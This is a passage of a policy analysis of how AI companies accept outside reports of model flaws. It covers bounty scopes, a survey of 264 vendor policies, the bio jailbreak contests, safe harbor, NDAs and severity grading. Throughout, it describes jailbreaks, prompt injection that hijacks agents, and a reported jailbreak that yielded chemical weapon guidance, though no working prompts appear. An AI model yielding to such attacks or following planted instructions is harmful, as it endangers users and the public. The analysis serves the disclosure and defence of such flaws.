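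Stein-Perlman was harder on OpenAI, saying its bounty excluded problems with its models altogether. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, including one for expanding its bounty to "model issues". The two accounts can both be right only if the program changed between July and December 2024, and the evidence that Wang and colleagues cite does not suggest that it did. For both points they rely on OpenAI's 2023 announcement that it was launching a bounty. A launch announcement is unlikely to show that a program has expanded, so at least the point for expansion looks doubtful.

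If OpenAI's bounty did exclude model behaviour, it would fail the test for a new bounty, which has to reward the disclosure of safety issues, and arguably the test for extending an old one too. Without those two points, OpenAI would have 23 of 30 overall, level with Google and behind Anthropic's 24. The average for outside reporting, which is based on only 32 points, would drop from 34.4% to 28.1%.

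Wang and colleagues blame such cases on the drafting and do not accuse the companies of bad faith. They note that unclear wording was a main source of disagreement between their two scorers. Where a commitment was vague, they gave credit for constructive steps, even to companies that were also doing things that undermined it. They say their result fits the safe harbor paper's argument that company policies suppress outside reporting. They also describe support for outside research as something the fourth commitment requires, which goes further than its text. A company that paid for some bug reports and threatened other researchers with lawsuits would be acting badly, but it would not be breaking the commitment.

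### What the companies said for themselves

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done about each numbered commitment. Amazon (2025) replied in late January with a general statement that did not go through them one by one. On outside reporting, it said it gives the research community incentives to help test its systems and encourages "reputable researchers" to find and report security vulnerabilities, including in its AI technologies.

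Both halves of Amazon's sentence are narrower than what researchers proposed. The proposals allow anyone to report, while Amazon addresses people with a reputation. Amazon also mentions only security, although the White House text mentions unsafe behaviour. The reply is still consistent with the commitment because Amazon had included generative AI in its existing vulnerability program, one of the two permitted options.

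Google's answer, sent the same month, did follow the numbering. Under the fourth commitment it listed the expansion of its reward programs, a public review of their results in 2023 and events for security researchers. It also said, ten months after the safe harbor paper, that its staff were working toward consistent, "researcher-friendly" safe harbor policies and usage guidelines. The commitment does not include legal protection, so Google did not have to mention the subject. That it did so suggests that the idea had reached the company's policy writers. But "working toward" consistency implies that the policies were not yet consistent. Neither company said in its reply how many reports about AI it had received or how many had led to a fix.

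In its own progress report, Salesforce cited a bug bounty aimed at AI-powered cyber threats as a way it encouraged outside discovery of flaws. Wang and colleagues did not award it the point because Salesforce had not specified that people could report flaws in its AI systems, which are different from threats posed by attackers who use AI.

Journalists found it just as hard to establish what the companies had done. *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories about their progress in mid-2024, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence on outside reporting and information sharing between companies.

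Dealing with flaw A would depend on the pledge's commitment to share information. Wang and colleagues credited just over half of the companies with sharing information with other companies, but for the largest developers the evidence was membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Membership gives a company somewhere to share a jailbreak, but it is not evidence that any company has shared one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

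### Who checks the promises

The White House did not arrange for the commitments to be monitored, and Wang and colleagues consider this the central design flaw. They recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as keeping them, and that each promise suit the kind of company making it. For example, they gave Palantir full marks on protecting model weights because it does not build frontier models, but zero on outside reporting. The zero seems fair, since a company can deploy a flawed AI system without having trained the model, but the commitments do not explain what such a company owes to someone who reports a flaw in a product built on another firm's model.

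Some later practices are better. Anthropic published a page listing its voluntary commitments next to the actions it had taken on each. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to other companies, but stress that the page shows only Anthropic's view of its own record. The White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse gave companies different duties depending on the platforms they run.

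Since 2025, companies have been able to report how they follow the G7 Code through a framework run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These filings could answer part of the complaint about monitoring, because they put companies' accounts in one place. But the companies are still describing themselves, and the Salesforce case is a reason to read the filings closely. They would be most useful if they included facts that an outsider could check, such as the address for flaw reports and the number received.

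The Seoul commitments are harder to judge, because Wang and colleagues scored companies only against the White House text. Their results give a rough picture, seven months after the Seoul summit, of the nine White House signatories that also signed there. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored two out of two for outside reporting; Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta scored one; and Cohere and IBM scored zero. The scores do not cover the seven companies that signed only at Seoul, which include xAI, Mistral AI and Samsung.

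## Which model flaws companies accept reports about

The pledges let each company decide which problems its reporting program would cover, and a company can close a report that falls outside that scope. In 2025 most AI companies with a reporting channel did not mention AI in their rules. Those that did generally wanted reports of stolen data and hijacked accounts. Only a few mentioned jailbreaks or invented answers, and most of those refused reports about them.

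### A survey of 264 AI vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) has the broadest count of what AI companies accept reports about. It covers the disclosure policies of 264 vendors, whose names came from lists of AI products that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes for corporate buyers. The lists span nine categories, including generative models, coding assistants and data science platforms. The sample excludes companies that only install a chatbot on their website or sell advice about AI.

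The search for each vendor's policy covered its security.txt file (a standard file in which a website gives its security contact), the main bounty platforms and web search results, and then the company's own site. It found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36%. The search may have missed some obscure addresses, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably miss them too. About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% had an unpaid disclosure program, and 21 gave only a contact address.

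Piao and colleagues compare the 64% of AI vendors that had some reporting channel with the 72% of Fortune 100 companies that run bug bounties. Only 40% of the AI vendors had a bounty, so the gap is wider than this comparison implies, though Fortune 100 companies are also much larger. The overall share with no channel, 36%, is a poor guide to the companies behind well-known chatbots, because only 8% of generative model vendors had none, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

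The policies of 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI. Piao and colleagues divided the AI passages in these policies into 422 pieces and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 pieces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One of the two then labelled the rest, so the detailed results depend mostly on one person's judgment.

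### What the 48 policies accepted

The policies contained 140 statements that put a particular kind of AI problem in or out of scope. The table lists the kinds that matter most here. Prompt injection means planting instructions for a model to follow, for instance in a web page that an AI assistant opens for its user. Model extraction means copying a company's model by studying its answers.

| Kind of problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
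|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions beyond the user's permissions | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Three of 264 vendors expressly accepted jailbreak reports and eight expressly refused them. The rest either had no reporting channel or did not address the question. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks is based on only those 11 vendors and would rise to 36% if one of the eight began accepting reports, so the counts are a safer guide than the percentage.

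The percentages also vary within the paper. Its introduction gives 17% for hallucination, which comes from dividing one acceptance by six refusals. One acceptance out of seven is 14%. For harmful output, one passage gives 45% and another 42%, and the counts support 45%. Even that figure probably overstates how often policies accept reports of flaw B, the chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The category combines harmful answers with "insecure" output, and some of the policies that Piao and colleagues quote accept reports of "insecure output handling". That is a software fault familiar to security teams, in which a program trusts a model's text without checking it.

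Vendors were most consistent when they described a problem by the damage it does to a system. Of the 32 statements about goals such as data access, authorization or system integrity, 29 put the problem in scope. A company that refuses jailbreaks will probably still accept a report of one that makes an AI agent reveal another customer's files, because that is also a data access flaw. Flaw A, the jailbreak that works on several companies' models, can't be described this way as long as nobody has used it against another user.

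Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with public evidence of harm. They linked about 320 cases in the AI Incident Database to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the cases, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about that kind of content. Some of the gap comes from the database's heavy reliance on news coverage, since journalists notice a chatbot's false claim more readily than a quietly patched leak. The comparison still suggests that companies ask outsiders to report the problems their security teams already handle, while much of the publicly reported harm is the kind found in flaw B.

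### Vendor profiles and how the policies changed

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles, which they call proactive, silent and restrictive.

The 46 proactive vendors tell reporters how to handle AI problems. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face, give definitions, examples or testing guides. Another 29, such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or attack types to an existing list with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI, Cohere and GitHub, exclude AI behaviour from their bounties and offer a separate unpaid channel, such as a form or an email address.

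The rules of 115 vendors with a reporting channel do not mention AI, but this does not always mean they refuse AI reports. The policy for Cursor, a coding assistant, did not mention AI, but the company still patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. For 49 of the 115, the platform that hosts the reporting program has added AI categories to its submission form, so a researcher can file an AI report without knowing whether the company will accept it.

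"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last profile, because 96 of its 103 vendors have no reporting channel and only seven expressly refuse AI reports. Tripadvisor, for example, declares attacks on its AI systems ineligible, while the Brazilian bank Nubank describes its exclusion as temporary. A company without a channel may be young or careless, whereas Tripadvisor chose to exclude these reports. The groups also do not quite match the earlier count, because 46 proactive vendors and seven refusals make 53 companies that mention AI, five more than the 48 that Piao and colleagues report.

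A comparison of archived copies of the policies found 205 AI-related changes between December 2018 and August 2025. Tripadvisor's exclusion was the first. Few companies followed until 2023, when seven updated their policies. At least 20 did so in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. About 38% of the changes added systems or problem types to the scope and 19% removed or excluded them, so the rules grew broader overall. Many of the rest adjusted rewards or testing rules. Microsoft made the most updates, mainly refining its rewards.

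The growth began before the March 2025 proposal for coordinated flaw reporting. About 70% of the AI mentions in the policies date from 2023 and 2024. Piao and colleagues did not ask companies why they changed their rules, but the spread of language-model products after ChatGPT seems a more likely cause than any academic paper.

### Seven large companies at the end of 2025

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven developers' bounties for flaws in their models. Anthropic was the only one that paid for jailbreaks. Google paid for several kinds of attack on its AI products but excluded jailbreaks, and Meta paid only for privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data. OpenAI had let selected safety researchers test new models early, without announcing any payment. The comparison listed no bounties for xAI,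 DeepSeek or Zhipu, though they may still have accepted ordinary security reports.

OpenAI set the clearest limit on reports about model flaws. The November 2025 rules for its security bounty excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had a verifiable security impact on a service in scope. Examples of excluded issues included jailbreaks, getting the model to explain how to do bad things, and several kinds of hallucination. These rules match Zach Stein-Perlman's 2024 description of the program.

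OpenAI asked people to report model issues through a separate public form instead, which offered no reward, and said its researchers could use these reports to improve the model. A newcomer could easily miss the form, since OpenAI's short page on vulnerability disclosure leads to the bounty and does not mention model behaviour. Patients who receive dangerous dosage advice could use the form, as could the finder of flaw A, although OpenAI promised fixes only for validated security bugs, not for model issues.

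Until Google rearranged its program in October 2025, it handled AI flaws under a program for product abuse, meaning harmful uses of a feature that works as designed, such as flooding Google Maps with fake reviews. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded producing prohibited, misleading or factually wrong content "in your own session", and named both jailbreaks and hallucinations in that exclusion.

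Google's new AI Vulnerability Reward Program still excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues (cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its makers intend) on their own. It pays for attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, steal model parameters or tamper persistently with a victim's AI environment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A prompt injection therefore qualifies if it causes this kind of harm, for example by emptying someone's mailbox. With bonuses, a single report can earn up to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

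Google wants complaints about content submitted through the feedback button inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that the button records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. This works well for a patient who has just read one bad answer, but less well for a researcher whose evidence is a rate of bad answers across 500 questions, because the button seems designed for one conversation at a time.

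Anthropic's bounty paid only for universal jailbreaks, but Piao and colleagues quote its disclosure policy as seeking reports on "model safety concerns" in Claude generally. Flaw B arguably fits that phrase, though the bounty would not cover it.

The Future of Life Institute did not compare Microsoft and Amazon, so the main evidence on them is what Piao and colleagues quote. Microsoft published a separate table for ranking the severity of flaws in AI systems. Amazon suggested that hallucinations may be a matter of "responsible AI usage" without a clear effect on security. Piao and colleagues place Meta in their most supportive group, alongside Google and Microsoft, even though its bounty excluded most safety problems. Their profiles therefore measure how clearly a company explains its rules, so a company that accepts few kinds of reports can still be placed in the most supportive group.

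| Company | What the bounty covered | What it excluded or sent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security bugs, plus invited contests on biological and chemical misuse | Jailbreaks, harmful answers and hallucinations went to an unpaid public form |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, by application | Its disclosure policy invited other safety reports without a reward |
| Google | Attacks that harm a victim's account or data, leaks and model theft | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and wrong answers went to in-product feedback |
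| Microsoft | AI flaws, with their own severity table | Jailbreaks, according to Stein-Perlman in 2024 |
| Meta | Privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data | Other model behaviour |
| Amazon | AI products within its existing program | Hallucinations without a security impact |
| xAI | No bounty for model flaws in July 2025 | Not applicable |

By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had adopted a weaker form of the proposal that flaw reporting should cover safety problems as well as security problems. They accepted some safety reports from anyone, but outside the process in which staff validate a finding, reward it and commit to a fix. Meta had not adopted the proposal in its bounty, and xAI had not adopted it either, at least not through a bounty.

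### Contests for universal jailbreaks

Companies' main exception to refusing jailbreak reports was for biological and chemical weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards whatever the question. Anthropic ran a bounty for such jailbreaks in August 2024 and another from May 2025, with up to $25,000 for a verified find.

OpenAI (2025) opened applications on July 17, 2025 for a contest on ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. It offered $25,000 to the first contestant to find one prompt that made the system answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting each time from a clean chat. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI accepted only vetted applicants and people it had invited.

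A similar contest on GPT-5 followed, with the same top prize. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications from people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applications closed on September 15 and testing began the next day, according to the listing for the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

The design avoids most of the difficulties that companies have with jailbreaks. A fixed set of questions gives the judges an objective test, paying only the first complete success prevents arguments over duplicates, and the subject is dangerous enough that nobody has to debate the impact. The same features exclude most reporters. The finder of flaw A could compete only if she applied while applications were open, the company admitted her, and her method was universal and got the named product to answer the biological questions. None of these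 contests would accept a jailbreak that made several models write convincing fraud emails.

### The reasons for refusing, and how well they hold up

Companies often give at least a brief reason for an exclusion. Among the vendors in the survey, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven called the behaviour expected, five said they could not reproduce it reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they had no direct way to fix it. Google explains its refusal of jailbreaks at more length in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Some of these reasons justify excluding one of the example flaws but not the other.

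Skyscanner, the travel search company, refers to "acceptable behavior from LLM models". The phrase fairly describes an occasional clumsy sentence but not flaw A, because a company that has trained its model to refuse a request expects it to refuse. Flaw B is less clear, because people expect a chatbot to be wrong sometimes, but that doesn't mean any number of errors is acceptable. If a company assumes its model gives one dangerous answer in 10,000 medical questions, a report of 40 in 500 shows a far higher error rate than it expected.

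Asana excludes AI bugs that have "no measurable security impact". This rules out flaw B, which exposes no data and lets nobody into an account. A company can reasonably keep such reports away from its security team, but it still needs someone else to receive them. Flaw A, the jailbreak, is harder to classify. Like a security exploit, it defeats a control that the company built, but the people it puts at risk may have no account with the company and no connection to its systems.

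Google argues that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing has harmed nobody else. The argument is weaker for flaw A when the output is useful for hurting people, because the user can copy it and act on it elsewhere. It fails for flaw B, because the patient who reads the bad advice is harmed in her own session and did nothing to provoke it. Google's abuse rules put both flaws in the same row, although the user is a possible attacker in flaw A and the victim in flaw B.

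The most practical objection is poor reproducibility. Google's staff found that even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough for them to reproduce the behaviour, partly because closely related models respond differently. They could not tell whether they were making a mistake, the reporter was wrong, or the behaviour appeared only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

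The objection is strong when a report contains only a screenshot, but weaker when it gives a measured rate. If a researcher sends the 500 medical questions along with the 40 dangerous answers, the company can run the same questions and check whether it gets about 40 dangerous answers, without reproducing any particular one. Flaw A should also be fairly easy to confirm, since a method that works on models from several companies is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one version.

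The remaining claim is that there is nothing to fix, but even when a quick repair isn't possible, a developer can use a report to decide whether to add a warning, restrict a feature or change the next version. OpenAI says in its rules that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Google says a model may have an unlimited number of jailbreaks, so stopping all of them may be infeasible. Both statements are plausible, and they are reasons not to promise a quick repair. A company can block the method in flaw A and face a variation the next week, and correcting the medical advice in flaw B may mean retraining the model.

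Piao and colleagues read such statements as an admission that companies sell products they can never fix. They took their paper's title from a line in Google's abuse rules, where Google describes abuse risks as "often inherent to product features." But that line covers all of Google's products, and the examples after it are fake reviews on Maps and bulk lookups of people's contacts. Google adds that such features need protections against exploitation at scale. A company that applied the same principle to chatbots would want reports about weak safeguards.

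Google also worries about duplicate reports, because it pays the first person to report a bug and has no simple rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. That is a convincing reason not to pay for each one, as the judges at the DEF CON trial found. For flaw B, duplicates are useful because if 300 patients complain about the same kind of dosage error, the developer learns how common it is.

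Google's early figures suggest that the volume of reports was manageable, at least with the narrow scope it chose. In the first year it received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate in its other bounty programs. It had paid more than $50,000 by then and more than $430,000 by October 2025. Most of the increase may have come from an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, which paid over $400,000 in rewards according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. After the first year, Google said it planned to give selected researchers grants to study excluded problems, including jailbreaks, so that it could learn how to grade them.

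Nearly all of these reasons are stronger arguments against paying for reports than against reading them. OpenAI and Google appeared to accept this, since both offered an unpaid way to report. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors set up dedicated channels for safety reports, track the trends and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. They do not ask companies to cover harmful content in their bounty programs. They also suggest future research into which department receives the reports that companies divert from their security programs.

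### How OpenAI reports flaws in other people's software

OpenAI also finds flaws itself, partly with AI tools that search code for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), dated September 22, covers flaws the company finds in open-source or commercial software that others maintain. An engineer validates the finding, and the report typically includes the impact, the affected versions and the steps to reproduce the flaw. A security engineer reviews the report before OpenAI sends it privately to the maintainer. A program manager keeps the record and handles the correspondence.

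If the maintainer does not answer or is unlikely to act, OpenAI may go to coordinators such as CISA or to the public. The policy follows almost all of the usual process for coordinated disclosure of software flaws, but OpenAI does not commit to a fixed timetable and reserves the right to depart from it.

A person who reports flaw B to OpenAI gets a feedback form instead. The difference is partly justified, since OpenAI cannot patch a model the way a maintainer can patch a faulty library. But OpenAI could follow most of the routine without knowing how to fix the problem, including validating a report about model behaviour, recording it and corresponding with the reporter.

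OpenAI's policy covers vulnerabilities in third-party software, and OpenAI checks each finding for security impact. If OpenAI's red team found a jailbreak that also worked on Google's and Anthropic's models, the policy would not clearly require or even encourage OpenAI to tell those companies.

### What changed in 2026

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Its safety and security teams sort the submissions together and can move reports between the safety and security programs, so researchers who choose the wrong program don't have to start again.

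Most of the listed problems concern agents, which browse, write code or act in other services for a user. OpenAI pays for reports of attacks in which planted text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. It also pays for reports of an agent carrying out forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and of other harmful actions if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. The remaining categories cover leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account restrictions and anti-automation controls.

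Hijacking attacks must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This addresses Google's complaint about behaviour that shows up once in a hundred attempts. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. However, the threshold excludes some attacks that could affect many people. If a planted web page hijacks an agent one time in ten, and users' agents open it 10,000 times, it succeeds about 1,000 times but does not qualify.

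OpenAI left jailbreaks out of the new program, so flaw A still did not qualify for a public OpenAI bounty. Flaw B has a slim chance because OpenAI can reward unlisted problems case by case. The reporter must show a direct path to user harm, which a dangerous drug dose provides, and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which a general tendency to give bad advice usually lacks. Her report might qualify if she traced the errors to a specific cause, such as a tool that fetches an outdated dosage table. The top reward of $7,500 also requires a consistently reproducible problem and clear recommendations for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

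The program moved OpenAI closer to the proposals because the company now pays for reports of some harms that are not security bugs. However, it covers only a short list of safety topics, so its scope is still narrower than the proposals recommended.

The biological contests became permanent and more generous. By March 2026 Anthropic was running its bounty continuously, offering accepted participants rewards of up to $35,000 and free access to a test version of its latest model (Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). One stated aim was to give people a legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating in public. OpenAI ran another round between April and June, this time with five questions and only in the desktop version of its coding product (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). On July 9, it turned that contest into an ongoing private program and doubled the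 top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

In the summer of 2026, a researcher whose universal jailbreak drew biological weapons information from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could therefore earn up to $85,000. She would have to apply to each program separately. If she found the jailbreak while participating in Anthropic's program, its confidentiality terms would bar her from telling OpenAI without Anthropic's permission.

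## The terms on which companies take reports

A company that accepts a report about its model also decides who may send it, how serious the problem is and when the finder may talk about it. These terms matter a great deal for flaw A, the jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because the finder probably broke a usage policy to discover it and may need to warn several companies at once.

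Most reporting channels are open to the public, though some limit who may take part. In their survey of 264 AI vendors, Piao and colleagues found such limits in 38% of the policies that mention AI and 28% of the others. Many of these limits concern particular countries or export controls. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) does not presume good faith for researchers who live in countries under US sanctions, whereas CISA's 2026 guide recommends accepting people regardless of nationality. The biological jailbreak programs are much narrower. OpenAI selects participants from applications that give a name, affiliation and experience.

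### Legal protection for testing a model

Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. That is about 32 of 48 policies and 22 of 120, so only about a fifth of the 264 vendors offered a safe harbor. Vendors that mention AI had fuller policies on almost every point, so the gap may reflect more experienced security teams. The count includes clauses that protect only people who look for ordinary security bugs.

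OpenAI's bounty rules of November 2025 go further, offering safe harbor for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". That condition is awkward because the policy suits software bugs. It requires researchers to stay within scope and communicate through Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the program, but it puts model issues out of scope and does not accept them on Bugcrowd. OpenAI probably meant to protect this research and did not adjust the surrounding rules, though researchers might still want written confirmation that they are covered.

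Anthropic's February 2025 policy is less consistent, because Anthropic invites reports from testing that its safe harbor does not clearly protect. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of answers, but it also welcomes reports about jailbreaks and gives an email address for them. The safe harbor protects people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with the policy. It covers legal action but does not mention account suspensions, which were the subject of half of the 2024 safe harbor proposal. Anthropic also still reserves the sole right to judge good faith.

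The wording had changed little by May 2026. Anthropic's public bug bounty policy from that month dropped the explicit exclusion of red-teaming, but it still put jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope. It gave a different email address for them, and its safe harbor was nearly the same. HackerOne, which hosts the bounty, has a field in its records for an AI safe harbor, and Anthropic's entry is blank. This is weak evidence that Anthropic offers no AI safe harbor, because the field for HackerOne's general safe harbor is also blank even though the policy contains a safe harbor.

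Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Google said in 2024 that these exceptions allow academics, journalists and security researchers to report problems through its feedback buttons. A researcher with a scientific purpose is therefore less likely to break the rules, but the exceptions include no promise about lawsuits or account closures.

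Someone measuring flaw B, the chatbot's dangerous medical advice, needs little of this protection because she can ask a chatbot 500 ordinary medical questions without requesting anything forbidden. The finder of flaw A, however, has to make a model produce output that its developer prohibits. OpenAI's promise gives her close to the scope of protection that the proposals asked for, while Anthropic's gives her less.

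### Whether anyone replies

About 65% of the policies that mention AI commit the vendor to a response standard, compared with 31% of those that don't. Piao and colleagues found that these commitments ranged from "within 90 days" to a vague "as soon as possible". For vulnerability reports, Anthropic promises an acknowledgement within three business days, and OpenAI promises a prompt initial response. OpenAI's rules contain no such promise for its model-behaviour form, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's three-day promise applies to an email about a jailbreak.

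In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published on August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in detail about not getting replies to reports. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for developers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address that xAI's bounty program gives for model issues. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

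This is Barton-Cooper's own account, and the article includes no response from xAI (now SpaceXAI). One email cannot establish how the company treats reports in general, and xAI may have fixed the problem without telling him. But he reported a very serious problem through the channel xAI names for that purpose, and a short reply from staff would have told him whether to keep trying.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the feedback tools that Google recommends for complaints about content. The "thumbs-down" button offers labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but they received no acknowledgement and could not track their report. They could flag a particular answer but could not describe the method that produced it. A developer needs to know a jailbreak's method to block further answers obtained with it. A separate form for legal complaints warns that submitting it does not guarantee any action.

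Gleave and Barton-Cooper have had to approach developers' staff directly to get attention, which most researchers cannot do. Even so, Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixing them and do not guarantee that they will act.

They conclude that a researcher outside the private programs has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons directly to a developer. Taken literally, this is too strong, because OpenAI has a public form and Anthropic and xAI have given out email addresses. The conclusion is sound if it means that none of these channels comes with a clear promise that someone will read and answer the report.

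They also suggest that developers may stay silent for legal reasons, since a record that a developer knew of a risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is plausible, but they do not identify a company that ignored a report for this reason. Ignoring the email also does not remove the record, and an automated reply is good evidence that the email arrived. An understaffed inbox would explain Barton-Cooper's experience equally well.

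### Confidentiality agreements

Participants in the private biological programs can expect someone to grade their work, but they must first sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic lets them reveal that the program exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program, or reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards or the names of other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish whatever they submit.

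OpenAI's terms are shorter and at least as broad. OpenAI said the NDA for its spring 2026 contest covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications, and the permanent program that followed also requires an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements have no end date. In coordinated disclosure of software flaws, finders normally stay silent for only a few months and can still warn other affected parties privately.

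The case for secrecy is good, and they accept much of it. Anyone who can paste text into a chatbot can use a published jailbreak the same day, before the developer has responded. They cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. Secrecy may also need to last longer than it does for software flaws. Google has argued that a model may have unlimited jailbreaks, and if so, a blocked method may still help an attacker find a variation that works. The test questions also need protection, because contestants could rehearse with a public list.

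These arguments justify hiding the prompts and the harmful outputs. They are much weaker reasons to hide that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it, and they are no reason to keep the flaw from another affected developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs roughly along these lines. Prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could notify governments and other affected companies.

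Anthropic already follows part of this advice for ordinary security bugs. Its 2025 disclosure policy asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict such reports. The biological program has no such exception, so a finder needs Anthropic's permission to warn OpenAI about a jailbreak for biological weapons information that works on both companies' models. Such a warning is presumably more urgent than one about a shared software bug.

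Google's motto for its bounty programs is "we buy bugs, not silence". It asks for reasonable notice before publication, and a finder who publishes before Google has had time to fix the flaw forfeits the reward. Otherwise Google does not try to control what finders disclose, and it often comments on their drafts. It confirmed in 2024 that this policy applies to generative AI. Google's terms look more permissive than OpenAI's and Anthropic's partly because its bounty excludes jailbreaks, so it has not had to decide whether it would pay for a universal method of extracting weapons instructions and then let the finder publish it.

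OpenAI and Anthropic both use time limits elsewhere. OpenAI aims to give permission to publish security findings within 90 days of receiving a report. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it works to a 90-day disclosure deadline, with new timelines due to apply from January 2027. An open-ended NDA gives the finder no such limit. Where a client has switched disclosure off, HackerOne's standard rules similarly bar the finder from publishing a report without the client's permission, even if the client does not answer or has dismissed the report as a duplicate or not applicable. CISA, by contrast, may publish when a vendor does not answer.

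It is hard to know how many people these terms put off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and wonders why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organization what is wrong with it. They also point to critical comments about OpenAI's spring contest on the forum Hacker News. One user said the work was within their interests but the NDA was too much to ask. These comments show that some people object to the terms, but not that the programs lack good applicants.

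### Who decides how serious a flaw is

The company that receives a report nearly always grades it too. OpenAI starts from the public severity ratings that Bugcrowd uses for all its clients, but can change a rating at its sole discretion. It promises a detailed explanation when it lowers one. Anthropic alone decides whether a vulnerability exists. In its biological program, it pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

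The grade affects what a finder earns. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs that published rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same price list for AI and ordinary bugs, nine paid more for AI bugs than for most ordinary bugs of similar severity, and four paid less.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that grading rules for jailbreaks are often unpublished and differ between developers, so a finding that one company ranks at the top may barely interest another. They add that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to give findings lower grades. They want each company to publish a rubric detailed enough for a domain expert to apply, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the overrides would appear in public statistics.

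The appeals idea resembles the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024. The "sole discretion" clauses allow neither an appeal nor a panel. Publishing the rubric is riskier, because in biology a list of exactly which details make an answer dangerous might help an attacker know what to look for. An appeal to an outside expert under an NDA would avoid that problem and seems the more useful reform.

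### The Fable 5 dispute

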